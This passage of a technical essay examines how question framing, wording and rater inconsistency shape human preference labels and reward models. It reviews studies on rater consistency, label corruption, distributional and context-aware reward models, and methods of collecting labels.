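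Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their probable cause. They attributed 25 (57%) to "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference and gave a score because the form required one. In one of these, a rater scored the same friendly answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases (32%), including the Kanye reply, they judged that the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever considerations stood out at the time. In one of those, a user asked for a story about chicken and dumplings and got advice on planning a cookbook, which one rater scored at both 100 and 50.

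Four of the remaining cases looked like mistakes. In one, the chatbot repeated the user's words, and the rater gave that reply both 47 points and 1 point. The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

The percentages are based on the researchers' judgement of the content, not on measurements of the raters. They classed greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would lead anyone to score a greeting high or low. They cite the fact that all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in this class as evidence that the classes are meaningful, but the type of content had helped them assign the classes in the first place. They acknowledge that the sorting was interpretive and that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking. The 14 constructed preferences are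 therefore replies that raters could have read in two ways, but we don't know whether they did.

PRISM's scoring method makes the cases even harder to interpret. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants wrote an opening request and saw replies from up to four chatbots together. They scored each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", without seeing the number. The chatbot with the highest score then continued the conversation, and at each later turn the participant scored two replies from it.

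PRISM participants therefore normally scored a reply beside at least one other. The neutral reply about Kanye might have looked good next to three that lectured the user and poor next to one that answered thoughtfully. If so, the rater's scores of 87 and 54 would reflect a difference in the replies shown beside it, even though the request, the reply and the chatbot were the same.

Some of the paired scores may come from a single occasion. In later turns, both replies came from the same chatbot, which can produce the same short text twice. Kirk and colleagues note that these replies were more alike in style and content than replies from different chatbots, but they don't say how often two were identical. Two identical replies to one request would meet every condition that Ghafouri and colleagues set for an identical item.

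Several of the published examples look like later turns in a conversation. In one, the user thanks the chatbot for its helpful advice. Another is the exchange about changing the topic from slavery, which the same person is unlikely to have had twice. Gaps of 30 points or more are too large to be explained by the difficulty of setting a slider without numbers to the same place twice, but a participant who noticed a duplicate might have scored only one copy properly. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, as we would expect if the slider started there and the participant didn't move it.

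Someone could check this in the public data, which groups scores by conversation and turn. Until someone does, the two scores for the Kanye reply are weak evidence that a rater's reading changed over time.

### Similar requests in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same request twice, but one of the researchers judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where someone scored both requests in one of these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points.

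| Subject of the two requests | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The second wording of the reactor request lowered the average harm rating by 15 points. With the app requests, the average hardly changed because individual changes cancelled out, although more than a fifth of raters moved by over 30 points. A developer who averaged many raters would therefore score the two app requests about the same but find one reactor request clearly less harmful than the other.

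The wording may not have caused all of these changes, because no one scored an identically worded request twice. If raters' scores often changed by 30 points when the same request was repeated word for word, the app result would be unremarkable.

The requests in a pair are also less equivalent than the analysis assumes. The Goldman Sachs requests are for different facts and are alike mainly in being harmless. One of the app requests includes an assurance that nobody will exploit the weaknesses, while the other is for detailed steps. One reactor request mentions ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximizing power output, which could sound like an ordinary engineering aim until the reader reaches the part about suppressing automatic shutdowns. A careful rater could defend giving different scores to the two requests in a pair.

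The same paper's 15-person survey found that rewording two requests shifted the average score by 17.7 points, but its results are hard to reconcile. Ghafouri and colleagues report that about 13% of the participants, or two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. Yet the spread they give around the 17.7-point average implies that the average score for one of the requests shifted by at least 25 points. That would require both people to move across almost the whole scale and the other 13 to each move nearly 15 points in the same direction. At least one of the figures is probably wrong, so the survey adds little to the evidence from PluriHarms.

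### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that rater inconsistency is a source of bias, because inconsistent raters in PluriHarms scored requests as less harmful. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. Adding more raters would average out the errors of careless or undecided raters only if those errors were equal in both directions.

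This analysis, however, measures consistency by how similarly a person scored different requests on the same theme, not by whether they repeated a score. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in that person's scores across random sets of requests. Someone who gave every privacy request 80 points would therefore count as perfectly consistent, and more consistent than someone who carefully distinguished mild privacy requests from serious ones.

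Raters who score near the top of the scale also have less room to vary. Dividing by each person's own variation corrects for this only partly, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are four serious themes and one mild one, with five requests in each. A lenient rater gives the requests in every serious theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and those in the mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater would score every request 50 points higher, but the scale stops at 100, so all the serious requests get 100. The lenient rater's inconsistency is 0.40 in every theme. The strict rater's averages 0.26, which is lower only because of the limit at 100.

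The top of the scale doesn't always have this effect. With just one serious theme and one mild one, the same two raters would score 0.27 and 0.35, so the strict rater would appear less consistent. The effect might therefore explain much of the correlation or none of it. Repeating the analysis using only requests that few people scored near either end of the scale could show which.

The reported effects of removing inconsistent raters also look too large. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and they present this difference as the shift that filtering produces. But removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by only half that difference, or between 6 and 7 points.

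They also report that filtering reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all raters on 17 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. The 18.6% may combine both counts, in which case the 17 reversals from keeping only consistent raters would be about 11% of requests.

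Filtering out the more lenient half of the raters will inevitably reverse some verdicts. These reversals don't show that the stricter verdicts are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Researchers can also test whether raters recognize a choice they have just made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's public preference data. After half of the choices, workers saw a single reply, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain in writing why they chose it. Four times per worker, the reply shown was the one they had rejected. Workers objected in 18 of these 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

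Psychologists call this choice blindness. As Wu recounts, Johansson and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to choose between two faces and then secretly switching them. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made. In a later experiment that reversed answers to moral questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes, perhaps because they held firmer views on moral questions than on faces.

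Some raters who did not object were aware of the swap. Wu used AI models to compare each written reason with the two replies, then checked the results by hand.

| What the worker wrote | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fitted the reply they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the reply on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| A reason too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

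In more than a third of the cases, the reason the worker gave fitted their real choice. One worker praised details about Columbus's aims that appeared only in the original reply. These workers may have remembered what they liked and barely looked at the new page.

The workers defended the rejected reply in only about a fifth of the cases. One worker had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The form then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

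Nine workers never objected to a swap but showed some awareness of the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, which brought the share of workers who showed any awareness to 40%. A worker who wants to finish a batch has little reason to object and could mistake a swap for a technical fault.

Even so, the experiment shows that raters can be unsure which reply they chose moments after choosing it. Many may not have cared much when they chose. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so either many of the pairs were close or many raters weren't reading carefully.

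The experiment doesn't test whether raters keep the same reading, because nobody judged the same pair twice. A rater could forget which reply they clicked and, a week later, still find the neutral reply about Kanye evasive and reject it again. Wu lists the stability of repeated choices as a question for future research.

The experiment also doesn't show that the original labels were wrong. The workers chose with both replies in view, before the swap, and a developer would have stored that original choice. A worker who didn't notice the swap may still have chosen the reply they preferred. The 91% therefore doesn't estimate how many labels are faulty, and researchers can't use it to decide how many labels to corrupt in a reward-model experiment like the one Wu also ran.

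Choice blindness makes retests harder to interpret. Wu cites another experiment with faces, in which the switches influenced what people preferred when they chose again. If people like something more because they believe they chose it, a rater who remembers an earlier label may repeat it for that reason. Some within-rater agreement would then occur because the first label influenced the second, even if the rater had no persistent reading of the response.

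It also gives more reason to doubt explanations written after a choice, since workers who could justify a reply they had rejected could presumably also invent a reason for one they had chosen.

### Persistent readings, fresh readings and weak preferences

The 68% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* lies between the 86% that the model of the Kanye pair predicts for persistent readings and the 50% it predicts for fresh readings or weak preferences. It is also an average over many pairs, and the better reply may have been clearer in some pairs than in others. Suppose people chose the better reply 95% of the time in half of the pairs and chose at random in the rest. Agreement would be about 90% in the first half and 50% in the second, or 70% overall, without any persistent readings.

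The translation experiment is the best evidence that something about each rater persists from one judgement to the next. Students agreed with their own earlier judgements about twice as well as with one another's, which wouldn't happen if they had read each translation afresh every time or had all shared the same weak preference. But Kreutzer and colleagues didn't vary the frame, so the lasting difference between students could have been in what they valued in a translation rather than in how they read it.

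In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a reply "much better" didn't prefer it three days later in 12 of 46 cases. Weak preferences are a poor explanation for these changes, because someone who finds two replies about equally good has little reason to call one much better. A fresh reading, a careless click or a change in what the person needed would each explain them. Like the teacher in Zaller and Feldman's interviews, a rater might also give a firm answer in both sessions for different reasons. Raters could add notes explaining their choices, so any notes from both sessions might show whether someone had come to see a reply differently.

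The published analysis of the PRISM cases doesn't establish that the same reply appeared on separate occasions or that it appeared beside similar alternatives. Without both, the cases can't support the idea that raters form a fresh reading each time, although the 14 that Ghafouri and colleagues class as constructed preferences look most like fresh readings. The PluriHarms scores suggest that wording can affect a judgement, but without repeated requests they can't show whether a rater would return to the same reading.

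## What a reward model learns from labels that depend on framing

A reward model takes the request and a reply as input, but usually not the heading the rater saw. If the heading affects which reply raters prefer, the model has to fit two conflicting sets of labels with one score per reply.

In the numerical model of the Kanye pair, 78% of raters chose the neutral reply under "Sensitive topics" and 35.5% chose it under "Requests for an opinion". The Bradley–Terry formula converts the share $p$ who chose the neutral reply into a score gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$ in its favor. The gap is +1.27 for labels from the first heading and −0.60 for labels from the second. If half of the labels come from each heading, the share is about 57% and the gap is +0.27.

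That is close to a tie, although the raters have strong preferences. The gap is +2.94 among those who find the reply balanced and −2.20 among those who find it evasive.

Even a near tie can have a large effect on the chatbot, depending on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) restates a standard result: the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reply's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the chatbot can give only the two Kanye replies and is equally likely to give either at first. The table shows how often it would give the neutral one after training.

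| Source of the labels | Score gap | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sensitive topics" | +1.27 | 93% | over 99% |
| "Requests for an opinion" | −0.60 | 23% | under 1% |
| Half from each | +0.27 | 63% | 94% |

When the penalty is weak, a reply that wins 57% of the labels becomes the chatbot's answer 94% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it shifts the chatbot's answers in the same direction.

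### One frame for a whole class of prompts

When labels come from both headings, they contradict each other, which keeps the gap small. The problem would be worse if the developer's software put every question about a public figure under "Sensitive topics". The labels for these questions would then mostly agree, and the reward model would learn to score neutral replies to them about 1.27 higher. It would probably do the same for politicians and athletes no rater was asked about, and the chatbot would learn to avoid verdicts on all of them.

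Developers usually check a reward model by setting aside some labels and testing how often the model gives the chosen reply the higher score. If raters saw the same heading when they produced those labels, this check won't reveal that the model has learned the heading's effect, because such a model will do better on the test than one that hasn't.

The problem is also easy to miss because it involves few labels. Suppose questions about public figures make up 10% of the data, and the heading changes 42.5% of their labels (the difference between 78% and 35.5%). Only about 4% of all labels change, but that is enough to reverse the reward model's preference for that whole class of questions.

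### Training on swapped labels

No published study appears to have trained reward models on the same chatbot replies labeled under different frames. The closest evidence comes from experiments that deliberately corrupt labels. Wu took the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, and swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version, repeated the training with different random seeds, and tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

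The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen reply above the rejected one. According to curves Wu fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of the labels halves the smaller model's margin, and swapping 32.6% halves the larger model's. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, barely moved at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

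Wu presents the contrast as a warning that damage may not show up in accuracy, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts much of it. If 95% of raters prefer a reply and 16.3% of the labels are swapped at random, the share falls to about 80% and the implied reward gap falls from 2.94 to 1.41. Most labels still favor the reply, as they would at any swap rate below half. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so with enough data it should survive random swaps. A smaller margin is a sensible response to less reliable labels. If every margin shrank by the same proportion, a developer could compensate by lowering β.

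However, with 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. About 6% of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Retraining on identical labels would probably have changed some of these rankings too.

Other researchers disagree about how much random flips matter. Wu cites work in which reward models withstood flip rates of up to 30% or 40%, while Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a 10% increase in flips reduced a chatbot's win rate by 30%. The win rate depends on what the chatbot writes after training, so it can fall even when the reward model still ranks most test pairs correctly.

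Wu also used a best-of-N test to examine how damaged reward models affect the choice of replies. A chatbot wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Wu selected each reward model's highest-scoring reply from sets of 1 to 64, then scored the selections with the model trained on the original labels. Selecting replies with that same model improved the score by 0.335. Selecting them with the model trained with 50% of labels swapped was no better than choosing at random.

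Every damaged model still gave its own picks higher scores as the sets of replies grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization, but any scoring system would produce it, because adding replies can't lower the best score. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's rising scores as evidence that the replies are improving.

The judge in this test had learned from HH-RLHF, so any framing effects in the original labels count as correct. Wu also notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, and infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise. That estimate may be too low, because if researchers and raters made independent errors equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time.

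### Swapping the clearest or the closest pairs

A frame is more likely to flip a close choice than a clear one, so random swaps imitate framing poorly. Wu therefore also swapped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the largest-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model ranked 23% of test pairs differently after the largest-margin swaps and 40% after the smallest-margin swaps, compared with 20% after the same number of random swaps.

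Framing might do less damage than this, because reversing all of the closest pairs is much more severe than flipping some of them. If a frame flipped half of them at random, their labels would be useless, but the model could still learn the right preferences from the other 70% of the data. Reversing all of them teaches the model a consistent but wrong pattern.

The result is also surprising. When a pair is close, raters split almost evenly, so reversing the labels should make little difference, whereas reversing a clear pair should teach the model a serious mistake. Wu suggests that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. They do contribute more than correctly labeled clear pairs, but the Bradley–Terry loss produces the largest updates on clear pairs with swapped labels. Someone should repeat the experiment before developers decide which pairs to protect.

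### Whether better noise models can absorb the error

Ghafouri and colleagues describe a reasonable objection to worries like these, though they don't accept it. The objection is that statisticians can already handle messy labels by estimating separate parameters for each rater, accounting for the effects of particular items, and collecting enough labels for the remaining errors to average out.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data will still rank replies by their average value if hidden context shifts the value of each reply by a random amount, drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution for every reply.

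Momentary lapses and passing moods may come close to meeting this condition, but a heading that makes only neutral replies look better does not. Separate parameters for each rater can help when one rater always finds neutral replies evasive and others don't. But if every rater saw the same heading, its effect can't be estimated by comparing them.

Xu and colleagues go further and estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. If $p$ is the true probability that raters prefer a reply and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that something flips the label, the observed probability is

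$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Their method estimates $\varepsilon$ for each pair from the length of the replies, how predictable their wording is to the model, and how far apart their scores are. They use it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. They prove that if the flip probabilities are accurate, training on flipped labels gives the same result as training on clean ones, given enough data.

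In their experiments, they flipped 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A one-billion-parameter model trained with their method then reached 70.8% accuracy on clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for the best of the other methods. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method reached 78.9% and ordinary DPO reached 65.0%.

But the simulated flips followed a formula, which used the same three features to give each pair a flip probability. The researchers flipped the label whenever that probability was high enough. There was therefore a pattern for the method to detect, even though they let it use only length. In fact, the billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate with 40% of the labels flipped than with 10%. A real framing effect may be unrelated to length or predictable wording.

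A developer could add the heading as a fourth feature, but would still have to decide which labels it had flipped. Under "Requests for an opinion", 35.5% of raters choose the neutral reply. The formula fits this result if the true share is 35.5% and no labels have flipped, but it also fits if the true share is 78%, as under the other heading, and 76% of the labels have flipped. Xu and colleagues assume that raters start with a true preference, which distractions or tampering then corrupt, but there may be no single true preference to recover when a reply has two defensible readings.

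### Scores with a spread

Hidden context causes another problem because a choice between two replies doesn't record how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a reply beats the alternatives. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and find information about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, slightly annoying. If these users make up 80% of the total and the other 20% need the information to afford college, a chatbot trained on all their labels will learn to leave it out.

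Differences in how raters read a reply can have a similar effect. If most raters read a reply as harmless and a few read it as dangerous advice, the labels reflect how many raters held each reading, not how bad the danger would be. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value of a reply. Skipping the reward model doesn't help, because *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also follows the Borda count.

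Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where raters followed different instructions for each half of the data. Raters preferred the more helpful and honest reply in one half and the more harmless reply in the other, and the combined data gave the reward model no information about which instruction applied.

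The model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the text itself for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. It had therefore picked up signs of the difference in instructions without being given that information, although the two halves also differ in their prompts.

They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time. One of their distributional models did so 32% of the time when they compared average scores, but only 13% when they compared scores near the bottom of each reply's range. This model judged helpfulness about as well as the ordinary one, with 66% accuracy against 68%. A cautious developer can therefore use the low scores to avoid replies that look good under one instruction and terrible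 under another.

Disagreement about everyday replies is harder to detect. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. About a fifth of the disagreements the researchers analyzed involved an underspecified request. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply described itself as a database server and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

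Ordinary reward models gave the two replies clearly different scores even when raters strongly disagreed about which was better. One model was trained on the raters' combined judgements to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. The average gap between its scores for the two replies was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 where some strongly preferred one reply and some the other, and 0.86 where most raters called a tie.

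Developers can make this worse by keeping only the majority's choice. If five raters judge the Kanye pair and the developer keeps one majority label, the implied gap under "Sensitive topics" grows from 1.27 to 2.52, and under "Requests for an opinion" it grows from −0.60 to −1.14. The reward model then learns an effect about twice as strong for each heading.

Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on every rater's answer, including ties and slight preferences. These models predicted raters' choices about as well as ordinary models and were better at identifying disputed pairs. Given one disputed pair and one on which raters agreed, the best model would identify the disputed pair 65% of the time. Ordinary models did so 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best model is therefore useful for choosing pairs to review, but it would miss many disputed ones.

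Distributional models can help with a framing error only if the data include more than one frame. If half of the labels for neutral replies come from each heading, the conflict should widen the range of predicted scores. If all of them come from "Sensitive topics", the labels conflict much less, and it is hard to tell from the range that another heading would have reversed the majority.

A developer also can't tell from a wide range what to do. Saravanan and colleagues distinguish three responses to disagreement: averaging it out if it is noise, personalizing the chatbot if users differ, and asking for clarification if raters had no clear preference. In their simulations, a rule that used only single forced choices was little better than chance at picking the right response.

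### Giving the reward model the context

A developer can write down the hidden context and include it in the reward model's input. With the heading included, the model could learn both gaps for the Kanye pair, +1.27 and −0.60, rather than a single value between them that fits neither.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the task into working out the context and judging the replies in that context. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true score gap in the correct context $c$, and let a hat mark the model's estimates. Then

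$$|\text{error}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term is the error the model would make even if it were given the correct context, and the second is the error added by inferring the wrong context. Suppose a reward model has learned exactly how people judge the Kanye pair under each reading, so the first term is zero. If the user wants a verdict but the model scores the pair as if the user wanted balance, it will predict a gap of +2.94 when the right answer is −2.20, an error of more than 5 points.

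To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better reply depends entirely on a stated context. In one example, which asked for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one reply covered nutrition and history and the other covered economics, and each was better under one of two criteria. Without the criteria, every model tested did no better than guessing. When given the criteria, existing models chose correctly 68% to 93% of the time, and a model the researchers trained on such examples reached 98.5%.

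These contexts were deliberately easy to apply, and models sometimes failed to apply harder ones. The researchers added an instruction to reward bad replies, which should have reversed most of a model's usual choices. On real chatbot conversations, their own model still agreed with the original human preference 52% of the time, and one of the existing reward models did so 72% of the time.

Later work suggests the difficulty remains. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models descriptions of a user's values and preferred style. The best score was 75%, although by design the right context always determines the answer. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a more direct check for models that learn a user's taste from earlier choices. The check reverses the labels on those choices, leaves the text unchanged, and counts how often the model's prediction also reverses. A model that uses only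 the topic and style of the examples will fail.

A context inferred from a rater's past choices can also preserve the effect of framing. Pitis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo needed only 32 choices to write a user profile almost as useful as the real one. Accuracy was 53% without a profile, 76% with the inferred profile and 80% with the real one. Their users were artificial and consistent. If a real rater had made those 32 choices under the heading "Sensitive topics", the profile might describe someone who values neutrality, even though the heading had caused the choices.

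*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that a model cannot infer an unfamiliar person's preferences from choices alone, and shows mathematically that adding response times can fix this. The time someone takes can indicate how strongly they prefer a reply. Response times may not help when labels depend on framing, though, because raters who notice only one reading could choose quickly whichever framing they see and still contradict each other.

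Stating the context works best for information that ought to affect the answer, such as a user's high blood pressure or the exact question on the form, and is less helpful for details that shouldn't matter, such as the heading. A developer who records the heading can have the reward model score new replies as if they had appeared under "Requests for an opinion", but the labels don't show whether that is the right heading to choose. And if every question about a public figure appeared under the other heading, the model's scores for those questions under this one would be guesses at what raters would have preferred.

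### Reward models asked for the best and the worst

The framing of a prompt can also affect reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every word and word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" They then repeated this with "worst" in place of "best".

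When the question used "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it used "worst", the models on average distinguished more sharply among negative words, but only five showed this clearly. Many fragments scored poorly on both questions, while noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both, so the two sets of scores were not opposites.

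Christian and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people chose between two vacations, one with striking advantages and drawbacks and one with few of either. People tended to pick the striking vacation both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel, which is clearly inconsistent because the two questions concern the same decision. The reward models' behavior is easier to defend, because "best" and "worst" call for different answers and a good scorer should make its finest distinctions among the words that could plausibly be right.

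Developers normally ask raters which reply is better, not which is worse, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among harmful replies. They did not vary the question that raters answered, so the cause could be something else. They also found that common words tend to score higher, and suspect that this comes from the language models that reward models are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up with many more wordings of the two questions, also traces biases in reward models to those language models. A direct test of the question's effect would train two reward models from the same language model, one on raters' answers to "Which is better?" and the other on their answers to "Which is worse?"

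## Ways of collecting labels that reveal or reduce the problem

A reward model can't recover a frame that nobody recorded, so developers who worry about framing have to address it while collecting labels. Some measures detect or prevent framing flips. Others only make raters agree more, which can make the data look better than it is.

### Repeating items and varying the frame

The simplest check is to show a rater some items twice. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) had ten people choose what they would want a robot to do in 1,800 scenarios. Each person saw 20 scenarios twice, with the repeats unmarked. The study then gave more weight to people whose two answers agreed more often.

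Twenty repeats are too few to judge one person's consistency. Someone who gives the same answer on 16 of them agrees with themselves 80% of the time, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The weighting also favors people whose readings persist, even if the developer intended a different reading.

Pooling raters gives a clearer answer. Suppose 200 raters each judge a pair like the Kanye pair twice, under a heading that makes the two readings equally likely. The numerical model predicts within-rater agreement of about 86% if readings persist and about 50% otherwise. The usual 95% confidence interval for an observed agreement rate $\hat p$ from $n$ repeats is

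$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If 172 of 200 choices match, the interval is 81% to 91%. If 100 match, it is 43% to 57%, so the developer could easily tell the two results apart. Even 30 repeats would usually be enough, with intervals of about 74% to 98% and 32% to 68%.

If ten raters in a real batch supply 20 repeats each, the 200 results aren't independent, because some raters are more consistent than others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same rater, the 200 results carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. The intervals widen to 78–94% and 38–62%, which are still narrow enough to be useful.

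A bigger difficulty is that many pairs aren't ambiguous. Suppose only 40 of the 200 pairs are ambiguous, and raters choose the better reply 95% of the time in the other 160. Overall agreement would be about 90% with persistent readings and 82% with fresh ones, and the intervals would overlap. A developer should therefore repeat pairs that already look ambiguous, such as those raters disagreed on.

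Having raters label the same response again under the same heading can't show whether a different heading would reverse their labels. Changing the heading the second time will still miss this effect in raters who stick with their first reading of the response.

Giving different raters different headings from the start is safer. Suppose two raters label each of 400 pairs like the Kanye pair. In 200 pairs, both raters see the same heading, "Sensitive topics" for half of the pairs and "Requests for an opinion" for the other half. In the remaining 200, one rater sees each heading. The numerical model predicts 60% agreement between raters who saw the same heading and 42% between those who saw different ones. The margin of error on this 18-point gap is about 10 points, so the developer would usually detect it. The comparison works even if a heading favors the first reply in some pairs and the second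 in others, effects that would cancel out in the totals. The 800 labels would cost at least $800 by Lambert's estimate.

The same design works for the wording of the question and for the items shown just before a pair. Randomizing the order of replies and items is less effective. It prevents one order from biasing all the labels in the same direction, but labels that flip with the order remain in the data as noise. To find them, the developer must also record the order and compare the labels given under each one.

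### Stating the context and scoring separate criteria

Telling raters who the user is should prevent flips caused by guessing, if the information is true. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, however, it raised agreement only slightly. Another proposal is to have raters judge separate qualities of the replies before giving an overall preference.

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) compared two ways of labeling 200 pairs of replies to writing requests. For half of the pairs, annotators just chose the better reply. For the other half, they scored how well each reply matched the user's intent, then its expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic, before making an overall choice. Quan reports that scoring first raised agreement on the overall choice by about five percentage points. It slowed annotators by only about 10%, since they spent most of their time understanding the requests and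 replies.

With three annotators and 100 pairs in each half, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points, so the gain may not be real. Quan also measured only agreement and didn't vary the frame, so the experiment can't show whether separate criteria make labels less likely to flip when the frame changes.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) helps show where raters' disagreements arise. It reanalyzes MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compared each pair of replies on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. Under the paper's strict rule, a reply wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The analysis covers 2,707 cases in which the rule picked a winner both from a rater's own criterion scores and from the average scores of the other three raters. The rule contradicted the rater's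 overall choice in 16 cases (0.6%) when applied to the rater's own scores, compared with 780 (28.8%) when applied to the other raters' average scores.

In these cases, raters who preferred different replies had usually already disagreed about the criteria, so criterion scores can help detect where raters disagree. If raters agree that the neutral Kanye reply is truthful but split on whether it is helpful, the developer knows to ask them what they mean by "helpful".

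The same result casts doubt on whether scoring by criteria removes framing flips, because a rater who finds a reply evasive can mark it down on several criteria. Some raters may also have picked a favorite first and then scored it higher on every criterion, which would help explain why their choices so rarely differed from the rule's.

Criteria can also conflict, and a form that lists them without ranking them doesn't determine which reply should win. In an example from Pan and colleagues, one reply to a question about getting to campus names two ways to travel and mentions cost, while the other is brief and recommends a single option. One set of weights favors the first reply by 0.70 to 0.30, another favors the second by the same margin, and the form allows both. Raters have to supply the weights themselves, and a heading could affect those weights as well as the reading.

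### Instructions that fix one reading

Better instructions can raise agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to judge AI replies to questions about images, with three experts for each item. In a pilot, some experts raised issues that the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. Unanimous verdicts on whether a reply was correct rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%.

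The new instructions told the experts to ignore questions such as whether the liquid was water or oil, without helping them find the answer. This is reasonable in a test of accuracy but wouldn't help when the whole issue is a reply's tone. The figures also seem to compare successive rounds of work, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

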